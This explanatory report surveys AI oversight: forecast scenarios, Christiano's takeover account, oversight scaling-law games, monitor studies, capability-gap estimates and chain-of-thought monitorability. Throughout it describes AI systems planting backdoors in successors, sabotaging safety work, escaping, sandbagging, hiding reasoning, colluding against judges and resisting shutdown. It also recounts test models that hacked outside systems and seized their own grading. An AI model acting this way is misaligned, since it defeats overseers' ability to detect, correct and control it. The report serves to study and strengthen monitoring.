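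*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes the most worrying failure as a harmful AI design getting through all the safeguards. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world adopts the plan. He also said that people at MIRI expect the plan to fail before the chain of trust begins, because the human decision-makers would approve AIs that only seem aligned. More monitors would reduce that danger only if they could distinguish those AIs from aligned ones.

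### What the alignment roadmap keeps

Plan A depends on a treaty. AI 2040 also comes with an alignment roadmap for a worse situation, Plan C, in which one responsible company leads its competitors by one to twelve months and has to manage largely on its own. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* reorganises that roadmap and credits the ideas to Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2040. They describe the original as a very rough draft and say that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of following it, because a company with so little time cannot make itself very safe.

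Greenblatt and Larsen keep the older assumption almost unchanged. They expect that the previous generation of AIs will probably train, evaluate and control future superintelligent AIs, but they say this while working out what a misaligned AI would want. Such an AI would see that whoever shapes each new model decides what that model values. Its best chance of lasting influence is to gain control of this process now, inside the datacentres of the company that built it.

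They therefore rank an AI that plants a backdoor in future models as the top threat, followed by one that sabotages safety research, one that gains political influence (for instance over the company itself), and one that escapes. They are especially concerned about rogue internal deployments, in which AIs run unmonitored copies of themselves on the company's own servers. An AI with enough computing power and access there could alter the next model directly.

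In AI 2027, OpenBrain worries that Agent-3 may not be clever enough to check Agent-4. The roadmap adds that the older model may itself be scheming, and monitoring would then give it the access it wants. A company would therefore have to monitor the older model about as carefully as the newer one. The roadmap is similarly cautious about security work, and would let AIs build the company's defences only if the company can control them or they are too weak to be plausible schemers. In the scenario with rival companies, Agent-4 meets neither condition and uses its security work to escape.

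Greenblatt and Larsen also define a limit for monitoring and other control measures. Max-C, for "maximum controllable", is the highest level of capability at which control still works. Beyond it, the AI can get past the company's measures, or those measures are too burdensome for the work the company gets in return. By default, the company would stop scaling once its AIs were generally capable enough to take over AI research and safety work, and it would spend most of its lead making them trustworthy. It might stop earlier if control seemed likely to fail sooner.

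Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that a still smarter model would help much during the pause. People would have to understand its research well enough to be sure it was correct, so the company would end up limiting the model to human speed. In practice, they expect real companies to push past these limits without deliberately deciding to, and to leave AIs in charge once people are too slow to follow events.

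### Christiano's account of a takeover

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI on people's judgements of its answers, and later led AI safety at the US government's main AI agency. He is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, speaking only for himself. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, though he stresses that any such number is a personal opinion.

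His account of how a takeover might start builds on a real incident. In July 2026, new models that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment found that cheating was the fastest way to complete their tasks. According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA podría ser mortal* (2026), the models realised that they would lose marks if the evaluators noticed. Before OpenAI noticed, they got onto the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, to learn more about how OpenAI was evaluating them. In less than a week, they effectively took control of parts of OpenAI's internal systems and gave themselves high scores.

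Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that OpenAI's models did not come to see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. The incident makes it harder to believe that Agent-4 would leave Agent-3's noise test alone, because OpenAI's models had much smaller aims than Agent-4 and still seized the system that was grading them.

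Punishing the cheating that evaluators catch may not help either. Christiano warns that models sometimes respond by learning to cheat more cleverly. OpenBrain has the same problem with Agent-4 in the race ending.

Christiano expects the conflict to widen as AI systems become more capable. These systems might see human interference as the main risk to their goals and prefer that people were distracted, or that everything people relied on had already been hacked. According to El Diario de Sonora, he described an AI that takes control of one company, spreads across the internet, absorbs other companies, recruits human allies and gathers strength until it displaces humanity.

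The human allies matter for monitoring because an accurate alarm is of little use if people disagree about who is to blame. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano imagines a government trying to shut down an AI while the AI spreads confusion. An ordinary person might not know whether the AI had gone wrong or whether a government or technology company was abusing it. Agent-4 does much the same when it tells foreign leaders that its shutdown was an American power grab.

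A month before the lectures, Christiano told journalists that people would soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and would have to rely on AI to measure and review other AI systems. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* (2026) notes that this reliance carries its own risks. One is that AI systems can obscure what they are doing, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

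In an interview with Patel (2026), *We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government*, he said that risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough for people to notice when things started to go wrong and react appropriately. His remedies overlap with Plan A and include transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. He also thinks companies should probably slow down now so that they can stop later if they have to.

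### One group's device

The scenarios by Kastner and by the MATS author borrow OpenBrain, its numbered agents and their 2027 dates from AI 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland were heavily involved in choosing the events of the MATS scenario, Kastner helped conceive it, and Greenblatt commented on it. *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists Larsen, Dean, Halstead, Lifland, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo as AI 2040's six authors, four of whom also wrote AI 2027. Largely one group has therefore been reusing and revising its own idea of AI monitors, so the idea's appearance in several scenarios is weak evidence that real companies will use such monitors.

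These authors predicted that a company in a race would rely on its previous model as the monitor. When they could choose the arrangement themselves, they used several monitors from different companies and kept the monitored models from pulling ahead of them. This suggests they see the previous model as a stopgap for companies with too little time.

Christiano comes closest to an independent judgment, because he did not write any of these scenarios and argues from recent progress in mathematics and from incidents such as the one at OpenAI. He supports the narrower claim that people will need AI to review AI because they cannot keep up with the work themselves. His reasoning applies equally to an older model, a rival's model or a specially trained monitor as the reviewer.

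| Scenario | Who watches whom | Capability gap | What gives way first | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race ending | Agent-3 watches Agent-4 | One generation, with Agent-4 already somewhat superhuman | Agent-3 can no longer follow Agent-4's reasoning | Human extinction |
| *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* | Agent-2 and Agent-3 watch the development pipeline | None, or one generation | The chief executive has monitors switched off | The chief executive takes control |
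| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | Elara-3 and Agent-4 examine each other | Small, with Agent-4 ahead | Agent-4 lets hackers steal its weights | Three AIs divide up space |
| AI 2040: Plan A | Several companies' AIs watch each AI | Limited by a pause at top-expert level | The authors most fear a harmful design passing every check | Superintelligence in 2040, after alignment research succeeds |
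| Alignment roadmap for Plan C | Each generation trains and controls the next | Must stay below the limit of control | The top-ranked threat is a backdoor in the next model | A handover to AIs, with takeover arguably the likeliest result |
| Christiano's lectures | AIs review other AIs | People can barely follow the work | AIs subvert their own evaluation | A possible takeover, spreading from one company |

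## How large a capability gap a monitor can bridge

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is only one generation ahead of Agent-3, yet Agent-3 can no longer follow its reasoning. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that outcome into the story, so it is little evidence of how far a real company's monitor can fall behind before it stops being useful. Researchers have begun to measure this by testing whether weaker models can catch stronger ones. The results depend heavily on the task and on what the monitor knows to look for, and sometimes hardly depend on general ability.

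### Skill at detecting and skill at hiding

Whether a monitor can catch a stronger model depends on how well the monitor detects a particular kind of misbehaviour compared with how well the other model hides it on the same task. Two models can be far apart in general ability, such as their average score across many tests, but close on this measure. If a model sends a password to an outside address in plain text, a monitor that knows the password can spot it, however capable the sender is. A deliberately weak experiment is much harder to spot, and a monitor might miss one even from a model of its own level.

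Models are also better at some parts of AI research than at others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. A successor may be far ahead of its predecessor in one of these areas and barely ahead in another. A single figure for the capability gap averages over all of them, but a scheming model can wait for the kind of task on which its monitor is weakest.

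### Elo ratings for monitors and the models they watch

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to relate monitoring to general ability. It treats oversight as a game between a monitor, called the Guard, and an opponent, called the Houdini, that tries to get something past the Guard. Each model plays both roles against every other model and earns a separate rating for each role.

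The ratings are Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. If the Houdini's rating is d points above the Guard's, the Guard's chance of winning is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

With equal ratings, d is 0 and the Guard wins half the time. At a gap of 200 points, 10^(200/400) is about 3.16, so the Guard wins 1 time in 4.16, or 24%. At 400 points it wins 1 time in 11, or 9%. Each further 400 points cuts its chances roughly tenfold.

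In this formula, d is the difference in skill at the game. To relate this skill to general ability, Engels and colleagues used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They expected a model's rating in any game to stay flat while its general ability is too low for it to really play, then rise linearly with general ability, and level off once it plays as well as anyone can.

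"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" first measures how performance depends on general ability in a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it. The weakest models' programs did about equally badly, stronger models' programs did better, and the improvement stopped once the models had found the perfect strategy. Between the two flat stretches, the slope of the curve shows how much performance improves with each extra point of general ability. If that slope is steeper for Houdinis, the models trying to evade oversight, than for Guards, the models monitoring them, then a company that makes all its models smarter also makes its monitors less effective.

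Engels and colleagues then fitted such lines to four games that resemble oversight more closely.

- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which sixth player is secretly eliminating them. The villagers are the Guards.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge, who is the Guard, chooses between them.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini alters a working program so that it still passes its original tests but gives a wrong answer to one particular input. The Guard reads the program and decides whether it contains a backdoor.
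- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates five months of events and decides whether the AI got out.

From the fitted lines they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points stronger in general ability.

| Game | What happens as general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
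| Mafia | Villagers improve faster than the hidden player | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters stay the same | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Attackers improve faster than reviewers | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Monitors improve, escaping AIs stay about the same | 9.4% |

Three of these estimates are close to the 9% that the formula gives when skill at the game differs by the full 400 points. By the same formula, Mafia's 13.5% corresponds to a gap of about 320 points in the game, and Backdoor Code's 10% to about 380. Debate's higher figure, 51.7%, is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In the other games, a player who acted at random would almost never win.

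The estimates are also extrapolations. The 14 models ranged from 1103 points for a small Llama model to 1377 for a version of GPT-4o, so no two were more than 274 points apart. Engels and colleagues assumed that the lines would continue beyond that range without flattening. They also allowed the Guards to close the gap in several stages wherever that improved the odds.

Backdoor Code is the game most like Agent-3's review of Agent-4's code, and it shows how much depends on these assumptions. Among the models that played, the attackers were at a disadvantage, and even the strongest hardly did better than 50% against the weakest reviewers. The 10% estimate assumes that attackers keep improving just as steeply as they become more capable. But stronger attackers did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the reviewer than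 those of weaker attackers. That kind of improvement has to stop when nearly every backdoor works, which would make 10% too pessimistic. However, models much stronger than GPT-4o may have learned to write subtler backdoors, in which case the estimate could be too optimistic.

The games differ from real monitoring in other ways. The Houdinis were prompted to deceive and had no goals of their own to protect. Their backdoors were short changes to single programs, often obvious to a person, whereas a real attack might spread across many files. Describing an escape to a narrator is also much easier than escaping. Engels and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and also that Chatbot Arena measures what people like as well as what models can do. Their percentages are therefore a poor guide to what Agent-3 would catch. The differences between the games are more useful, because they show that the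 same gap in general ability can favour the monitor on one task and the model it watches on another. Engels and colleagues conclude that in a good oversight task, the monitor starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than its opponent does.

### Chains of overseers

A company could try to bridge a large gap in several smaller steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next. OpenBrain plans to do this in the slowdown ending, where each Safer model oversees its successor. Engels and colleagues call this method nested scalable oversight, and it works only if every step succeeds.

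Their simplest case shows when it helps. Suppose that each extra point of general ability is worth one point in the game, for Guards and Houdinis alike. Call the total gap G, the number of steps n, and the Guard's advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability s. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is:

p = [1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − s)/400))]^n

If the Guard has no advantage (s = 0), dividing the capability gap into smaller steps lowers the chance of success. A single step of 400 points succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 24% of the time, but both succeed only about 6% of the time. If the Guard has a 400-point advantage and the final model is 800 points stronger, a single step again succeeds 9% of the time, but all four steps of 200 points succeed about 33% of the time. Small steps help here because the Guard wins most of its games against opponents only slightly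 more capable than it is.

Chaining can therefore only extend an advantage that the monitor already has. In Backdoor Code, where attackers gain more from extra ability than reviewers do, Engels and colleagues found that two steps were best only within a limited range of attacker strength. Against stronger attackers, a single step was best again. Even the more favourable example fails two times in three, which no company could accept as its main protection.

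The calculation also treats the steps as independent, although a fault that one monitor misses in its successor can weaken every later step. Engels and colleagues note that such dependencies could increase or reduce errors.

They also consider a company that has to repeat the process at regular intervals, where any failure is permanent. If each handover has a 10% chance of failing, the company's chance of still being in control drops below half at the seventh handover. A company that replaced its models every six months would reach that point after three and a half years, and one that replaced them every two months, after 14 months.

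### Knowing what to compare

In the Elo model, a monitor's success depends mainly on its capability. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, found monitors failing for other reasons. The task was to notice when an AI service that handles several customers' data gives one customer's information to another. Nine language models acted as monitors, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

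Xu first worked out how well any monitor could do if it saw only one exchange. If a customer asks for a delivery address and the service gives a plausible one, the monitor has no way to tell whether the address is the customer's or someone else's. If the service gives a blood type, something has clearly gone wrong. The limit is:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks that the monitor blocks and the share of clean exchanges that it approves. The total variation distance (TV) measures how different leaks look from clean exchanges. It is 1 when the two never look alike and 0 when they look exactly alike, in which case even a superintelligent monitor could not exceed 50% balanced accuracy.

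When TV was 0, all nine models necessarily scored about 50%. When it was 1, a check of about 20 lines of code scored 100% just by looking up whether the answer was a possible value for the field. The models averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. More capable models did not do noticeably better, and several of the strongest were among the worst because they gave nearly the same verdict every time. But with only nine models, Xu could have missed a moderate effect of capability.

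Xu then added one sentence to the instructions of seven of the models, asking whether the answer was of the right kind for the field. Their average score rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to a perfect score. The added sentence made no difference where leaks looked exactly like clean exchanges, so it had not simply made the models more suspicious. Xu could not explain the remaining 16-point gap, which greater capability might help close.

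Some leaks cannot be detected from a single exchange, so Xu let the monitor compare two runs of the same request between which other customers' background data differed. If the answer changed, the service was leaking.

| What the monitor had | Without a rule for comparing | With a rule |
|---|---|---|
| One exchange | 50.5% | 50.4%, with the second run imagined |
| Two actual runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
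| The customer's true data (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

Thinking harder about one exchange could not replace running the request again. Asking the models to imagine the second run was useless, because the imagined answer matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. Giving them the evidence without a rule helped a little, and giving them both the evidence and a rule helped a great deal.

This supports the comparisons that give Agent-2 and Agent-3 their best results in *AI 2027*, because those comparisons include a second run and a rule for comparing it with the first. Agent-3's line-by-line code review has neither, and given Xu's evidence, a more capable reviewer might have missed mostly the same problems.

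One difficulty with comparison is deciding what to compare. When Xu's monitors compared only the requested piece of information, they caught 99.7% of the leaks there but 1.4% of those elsewhere in the answer. When they looked for any difference, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean exchanges, since a language model rarely words an answer the same way twice. The method also did not transfer reliably to other faults. When Xu tested for sycophancy, where a model's verdict follows the user's opinion, two runs and a rule averaged 83.9%, but some models scored 100% and others only 50%.

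The leaks were accidents that nobody was trying to hide. Xu notes that a system that knows it is being tested can behave well during the test, and that applying the results to sandbagging is only an analogy. A scheming model could try to give consistent answers across both runs, as Agent-4 tries to do when it guesses which tasks Agent-3 will use for comparison. The study gives good reason to think a monitor's instructions can matter more than its intelligence, but it does not show that good instructions would let a weak monitor catch a strong schemer.

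Xu also cites an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026) in which a deliberate attacker spread its attack over a series of code changes. Monitors that read more of the history still missed most of the attacks. When the researchers added a monitor that tracked suspicious links between the changes, the share of gradual attacks that went undetected fell from 93% to 47%. A definite procedure again helped more than extra material.

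*Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger difference in size. A model with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) monitored sellers in negotiations over a used car, and one of the sellers was a model with 235 billion. The sellers knew that the transmission was failing and had instructions not to reveal it. The monitor could read their private reasoning, which makes such a gap much easier to bridge, and it warned the buyer whenever a seller concealed in a message what it had acknowledged in its reasoning.

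Buyers walked away more often with the monitor's warnings. But the less capable buyers often could not turn a warning into a fair counter-offer, and some accepted exploitative deals anyway. A capability gap can therefore still cause harm after the monitor gives a warning, if whoever receives it is also outmatched. Coffey and colleagues checked by hand whether 60 of the warnings were justified, but did not check how often the monitor missed a lie, so their results provide no detection rate to compare with those of Engels and colleagues or Xu.

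### From months to a capability gap

Scenario forecasts date their models by the month, and time horizons are one way to estimate how large a capability gap opens up in a given time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time of this horizon at about 3.6 months.

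Agent-3 is at work in March 2027 and Agent-4 in September, six months later. At METR's rate, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so Agent-4 would be able to complete tasks 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, times as long as Agent-3 could. If the horizon doubled every 1.8 months instead, the ratio would be about ten.

Faster progress is a real possibility. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The scores come from an index of many benchmarks, so they don't translate directly into time horizons. METR's 3.6-month doubling time may also already include some of this acceleration, in which case doubling the pace again would count that part twice. The threefold figure is therefore the better estimate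 for today's pace, and the tenfold figure illustrates what further acceleration would do. Outsiders can check little of the case for acceleration at Anthropic, because the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The gap between a monitor and the newest model grows exponentially, so small changes in the pace of progress matter more the longer a company keeps the same monitor. After a year at METR's current rate, the newest model could complete tasks ten times as long as the monitor could. At twice that rate, the tasks could be about a hundred times as long.

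Real companies may also train new models much more often than OpenBrain does. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, a month or two apart. At METR's rate, a model two months newer than its monitor could handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as its monitor can. That gap would be much smaller than the one Agent-3 faced, but the company would have many more handovers to get right. As the chain calculation showed, smaller steps help only when the monitor starts with an advantage.

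The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which would put the ratio between Agent-3 and Agent-4 between 2.9 and 3.6. The time horizons of individual models were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might affect the doubling time too.

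The ratio's implications for monitoring are less clear. METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with definite instructions and answers that a computer can score. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are also easy to check, and warned that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. Judging whether an experiment was designed honestly is one of those other tasks. If models are improving more slowly at this kind of judgment, the monitor is falling behind more slowly there, but the successor may still be pulling ahead in the coding skill it could use to hide something.

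Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside AI companies show much less progress than METR's chart. He points out that the length of the tasks OpenAI's agents could complete at 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's figures suggest that real work is harder. In October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, whereas Kinniment and colleagues found public models with time horizons of up to 27 hours.

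The length of tasks that agents can complete seems to be growing faster at lower levels of reliability. In March OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. The length they can handle at that level of reliability must have at least doubled in seven months. METR's rate implies nearly fourfold growth over the same period, which these figures neither confirm nor rule out.

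Even an exact ratio of time horizons would not give a detection rate, because there is no established way to convert time horizons into the Elo ratings that Engels and colleagues used. A model that can do tasks three times as long is not necessarily three times as good at hiding a fault. Time horizons also depend on human experts to set the length of each task, which becomes difficult once a model can do research that no person can. The scale is therefore least reliable for models like Agent-4, which is already somewhat superhuman at AI research and which OpenBrain would most need to measure.

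### Whether the effective gap is smaller

There are two reasons to hope that a monitor can cope with a larger gap than these comparisons suggest. The first is that checking work can be easier than doing it. Finding the factors of a large number may take a huge amount of computation, but anyone with a calculator can check the answer by multiplying them. Similarly, a model that could not have written a program may be able to run it and see that it gives the wrong result. The attackers' disadvantage in Backdoor Code fits this argument, since a successful backdoor had to work, pass the tests and escape notice, while the reviewer only had to recognise that something was wrong.

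Some researchers try to extend this advantage to questions whose answers are hard to check directly. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes methods in which strong models compete in front of a weaker judge, which gives each an incentive to raise points that weaken the other's case. The judge then has to assess a specific objection, which takes less skill than finding it.

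Confirming a fault that someone has pointed out is much easier than making sure there are none, which is what a monitor usually has to do. A scheming model can also put the fault where it is hardest to find. Debate helps only if the debaters oppose each other. Engels and colleagues note that advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge, which is a serious worry if both debaters are copies of Agent-4. Some work, such as designing experiments, also has no equivalent of checking a factorization by multiplying the factors, so checking it is almost as hard as doing it.

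An easy check also doesn't help if the monitor doesn't make it. Xu's models could have caught every leak by checking whether each supposed address looked like one, but they usually didn't check. Companies can correct this with better instructions once they know what to look for, which they may not if the sabotage is of a new kind.

The other reason for hope is that an honest monitor uses its full ability, while a scheming model may be unable to. A company can train its monitor to detect sabotage, give it tools and plenty of time, and show it examples of what it missed. The scheming model has to do its ordinary work well enough to avoid suspicion, keep track of its lies, and deceive successfully without practising where people might notice. If it can devote only part of its ability to hiding, the gap the monitor has to bridge is smaller than the gap in general ability. In the slowdown ending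 of *AI 2027*, copies of Agent-4 tell contradictory lies once they can no longer share their memory.

But a scheming model chooses where to hold back, and it can use its full ability to make that look natural. Agent-4 has also had practice, because Agent-3 graded it during training. Coffey and colleagues cite research by Yang and others on strong models trained under weaker supervision. Those models seemed aligned where the supervisor could judge them but misbehaved where it could not, and the problem grew with the capability gap. Xu's results show that a company also can't assume an honest monitor will use its full ability. Extra time helps the monitor only if the evidence is somewhere in what it reads.

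A scheming model can also make the gap look smaller than it is by deliberately doing badly on the tests of deception, sabotage or hacking that companies use to estimate its ability. The company might then conclude that the predecessor is still a good enough monitor when the successor is already much more capable.

One way around this is to measure detection directly, by planting known faults in the successor's work and counting how many the predecessor reports. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR said it aimed to establish scaling laws for how effective automated monitors are, which would let a company predict how quickly detection falls as the gap grows. The hardest part is getting realistic faults. Those written by people or weaker models may be easier to find than any the successor would produce. A scheming successor asked to write them can supply faults it expects its monitor to catch.

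## Whether the monitor can read the stronger model's reasoning

A monitor needs much less skill when it can read its successor's reasoning. A deliberately weak experiment is hard to recognise from its code, but if Agent-4 had first written that a small sample would hide the effect, almost any language model could have flagged it. In the car negotiations that Coffey and colleagues studied, a tiny monitor could expose a far larger seller because it could read the seller's reasoning.

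In March 2025, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o monitor a stronger reasoning model that was learning to cheat on programming tasks. GPT-4o was far better at detecting the cheating when it read the model's chain of thought than when it saw only the model's actions. *AI 2027* mentions the finding and notes that the cheating was detectable partly because the models wrote "let's hack". Both models are now long out of date, so the result is more useful for explaining why the method works than for judging how well it works today.

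In July 2025, 41 researchers, many of them at the leading AI companies, described readable reasoning as an opportunity that developers could easily lose (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*). They gave two reasons why a model's written reasoning may reveal its intentions. The model may need to think out loud on hard tasks because it cannot hold all the steps internally, and it may do so out of habit on easier ones. They also warned that the text is still an incomplete record and can drift away from ordinary language. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had forecast in *AI 2027* that companies would give up readable reasoning.

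A model's need to reason in writing offers better protection than its habit of doing so, since a habit is easier to drop. But that protection only covers misbehaviour that is too hard for the model to carry out without written steps. A model might need pages of reasoning to plan a long deception but none to slip one bad line into a program. As models become able to do more without writing anything down, fewer kinds of misbehaviour leave a written trace.

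### Neuralese

Today's language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, passing information through a fixed series of layers for each token. While working on a new token, a model can use its intermediate results for earlier ones, but the results of its late layers can return to its early layers only through the tokens it has written. If a line of reasoning takes more successive steps than the model has layers, the model has to write some of it down.

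A token can carry very little. *AI 2027* assumes a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so that choosing one conveys

log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits

of information. That is about as much as a single number takes up inside the model. Between layers, however, the model passes vectors of several thousand such numbers. A vector of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each holds 64,000 bits, nearly 3,900 times as much as a token. *AI 2027* says "over 1,000 times". These figures are upper limits, and a model might use only a small part of the extra capacity.

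A model with neuralese feeds these vectors back into its early layers, so it can keep reasoning without writing. *AI 2027* compares a model without it to a person with short-term memory loss, who has to keep making notes to remember what they were doing a few minutes ago. In the scenario, OpenBrain adopts neuralese for Agent-3 in March 2027. It also replaces the model's written notes with a long-term memory made of vectors, and many copies share some of these vectors.

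Anyone who wants to know what a model that reasons in neuralese is thinking must ask it for a translation, which may be dishonest, or try to interpret its vectors with imperfect tools. In the scenario, Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3, but further training makes its neuralese as alien to Agent-3 as Agent-3's is to humans. Nothing keeps the meaning of a vector fixed from one model to the next, whereas English words keep roughly the same meaning because people use them too.

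When *AI 2027* came out, its authors knew of no leading company that used neuralese in its best models. They thought this was mainly because neuralese makes models inefficient to train. A model that learns from an existing sentence can practise predicting all of its words at once, since it already has the words that come before each one. With neuralese, each prediction also depends on a vector that the model has not yet computed, so it must work through the sentence one word at a time. The authors expected better techniques to make neuralese worthwhile by April 2027.

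*AI 2027* acknowledges that its forecast of neuralese might be wrong. Models might instead learn an artificial language that is more efficient than English, or companies might train the reasoning to look nice until models could pass each other hidden messages in harmless-looking text. Either could replace neuralese in the story. But *AI 2027* says that if the AIs that automate AI research still think in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". Agent-3's failure as a monitor therefore depends heavily on one uncertain forecast about how companies will build their models.

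### What Safer-1 gives up

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to readable reasoning. It trains Safer-1 to think in English and avoids rewarding it for thoughts that look nice. *AI 2027* says this does not make Safer-1 aligned, because its training is largely the same as before and still encourages deception and power-seeking. But people can follow its chain of thought, so they would quickly notice any serious plotting.

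Reading the reasoning also helps OpenBrain correct the fault. The alignment team tries different training methods, reads how the model's goals differ from those in the Spec, and adjusts the training until it arrives at Safer-2. If the team could see only behaviour, it would have trouble telling whether a method had changed the model's goals or taught it to hide them.

Using a model whose reasoning can be read slows OpenBrain down. Agent-4 could make AI research go 70 times as fast as people could alone, while Safer-1 makes it go 20 times as fast. OpenBrain spends October training a model less capable than the one it had in September, while DeepCent catches up. The President then uses emergency powers to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from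 20% to 50%. A company without that kind of help might have to accept losing its lead.

The trade also assumes that models reasoning in English can become capable enough. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, a LessWrong post, argues that they probably can't. It estimates that a superhuman coder needs a 50% time horizon of about 800 hours, and that a model reasoning in text could reach this only with far more training data than developers could find. When the post appeared, the longest horizon it could cite was GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. Public models have since reached 27 hours, and at METR's current doubling time they would pass 800 hours in about a year and a half. That makes the post look too pessimistic about language models, but some of the newest ones do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their progress doesn't show how far readable reasoning alone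 would go.

Another assumption is that Safer-1's written thoughts are honest. OpenBrain uses techniques to remove euphemisms, subtle biases and steganography (messages hidden in ordinary-looking text). The scenario names these techniques but doesn't show how they would work. If one failed, Safer-1 might appear to think in plain English while leaving out what mattered.

OpenBrain must also be sure that Agent-4 hasn't interfered. In the story, Agent-4 is no longer running when the company trains Safer-1, but it used to handle much of the company's daily operations, and the alignment team has been retracing its interpretability research. Any fault it left in the training code or interpretability tools could still affect Safer-1. Agent-3, which helps continue the work, might miss such a fault because it couldn't reliably check Agent-4's work the first time.

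Safer-1 only postpones the problem of unreadable reasoning. Safer-3 returns to an architecture similar to Agent-4's, and the plan doesn't explain how Safer-2 reads Safer-3's reasoning, though what the team recovered from Agent-4's interpretability research may help. In the scenario, Safer-3 is not "exactly transparent" by April 2028, and its developers rely instead on a broader argument that it is safe.

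### Training that teaches a model to hide its reasoning

A company can keep its models reasoning in English and still make that reasoning less informative if it penalises them for writing about cheating. When the OpenAI researchers tried this in their 2025 experiments, the model learned to leave its intentions out of its chain of thought and continued to cheat.

Training favours whatever lowers the penalty, and leaving the cheating out of the written reasoning can be easier than finding an honest solution. A monitor that read only the reasoning would then record an improvement while the cheating continued. This is why OpenBrain doesn't train Safer-1's thoughts to look nice. A company in a race may still be tempted to use such a penalty, because it immediately makes the model look better behaved.

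### How readable reasoning is in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has followed this problem most closely. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits. They found that existing oversight methods work fairly well but depend on features of today's models that may not last. The paper lists more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. It describes the chain of thought as the most informative thing a monitor can read, but also as under significant pressure. Newer methods are not yet mature enough to replace it.

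Seven months later, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) presented AISI's measurements in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They report that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers now typically have one frontier AI monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning, so current practice relies on these properties.

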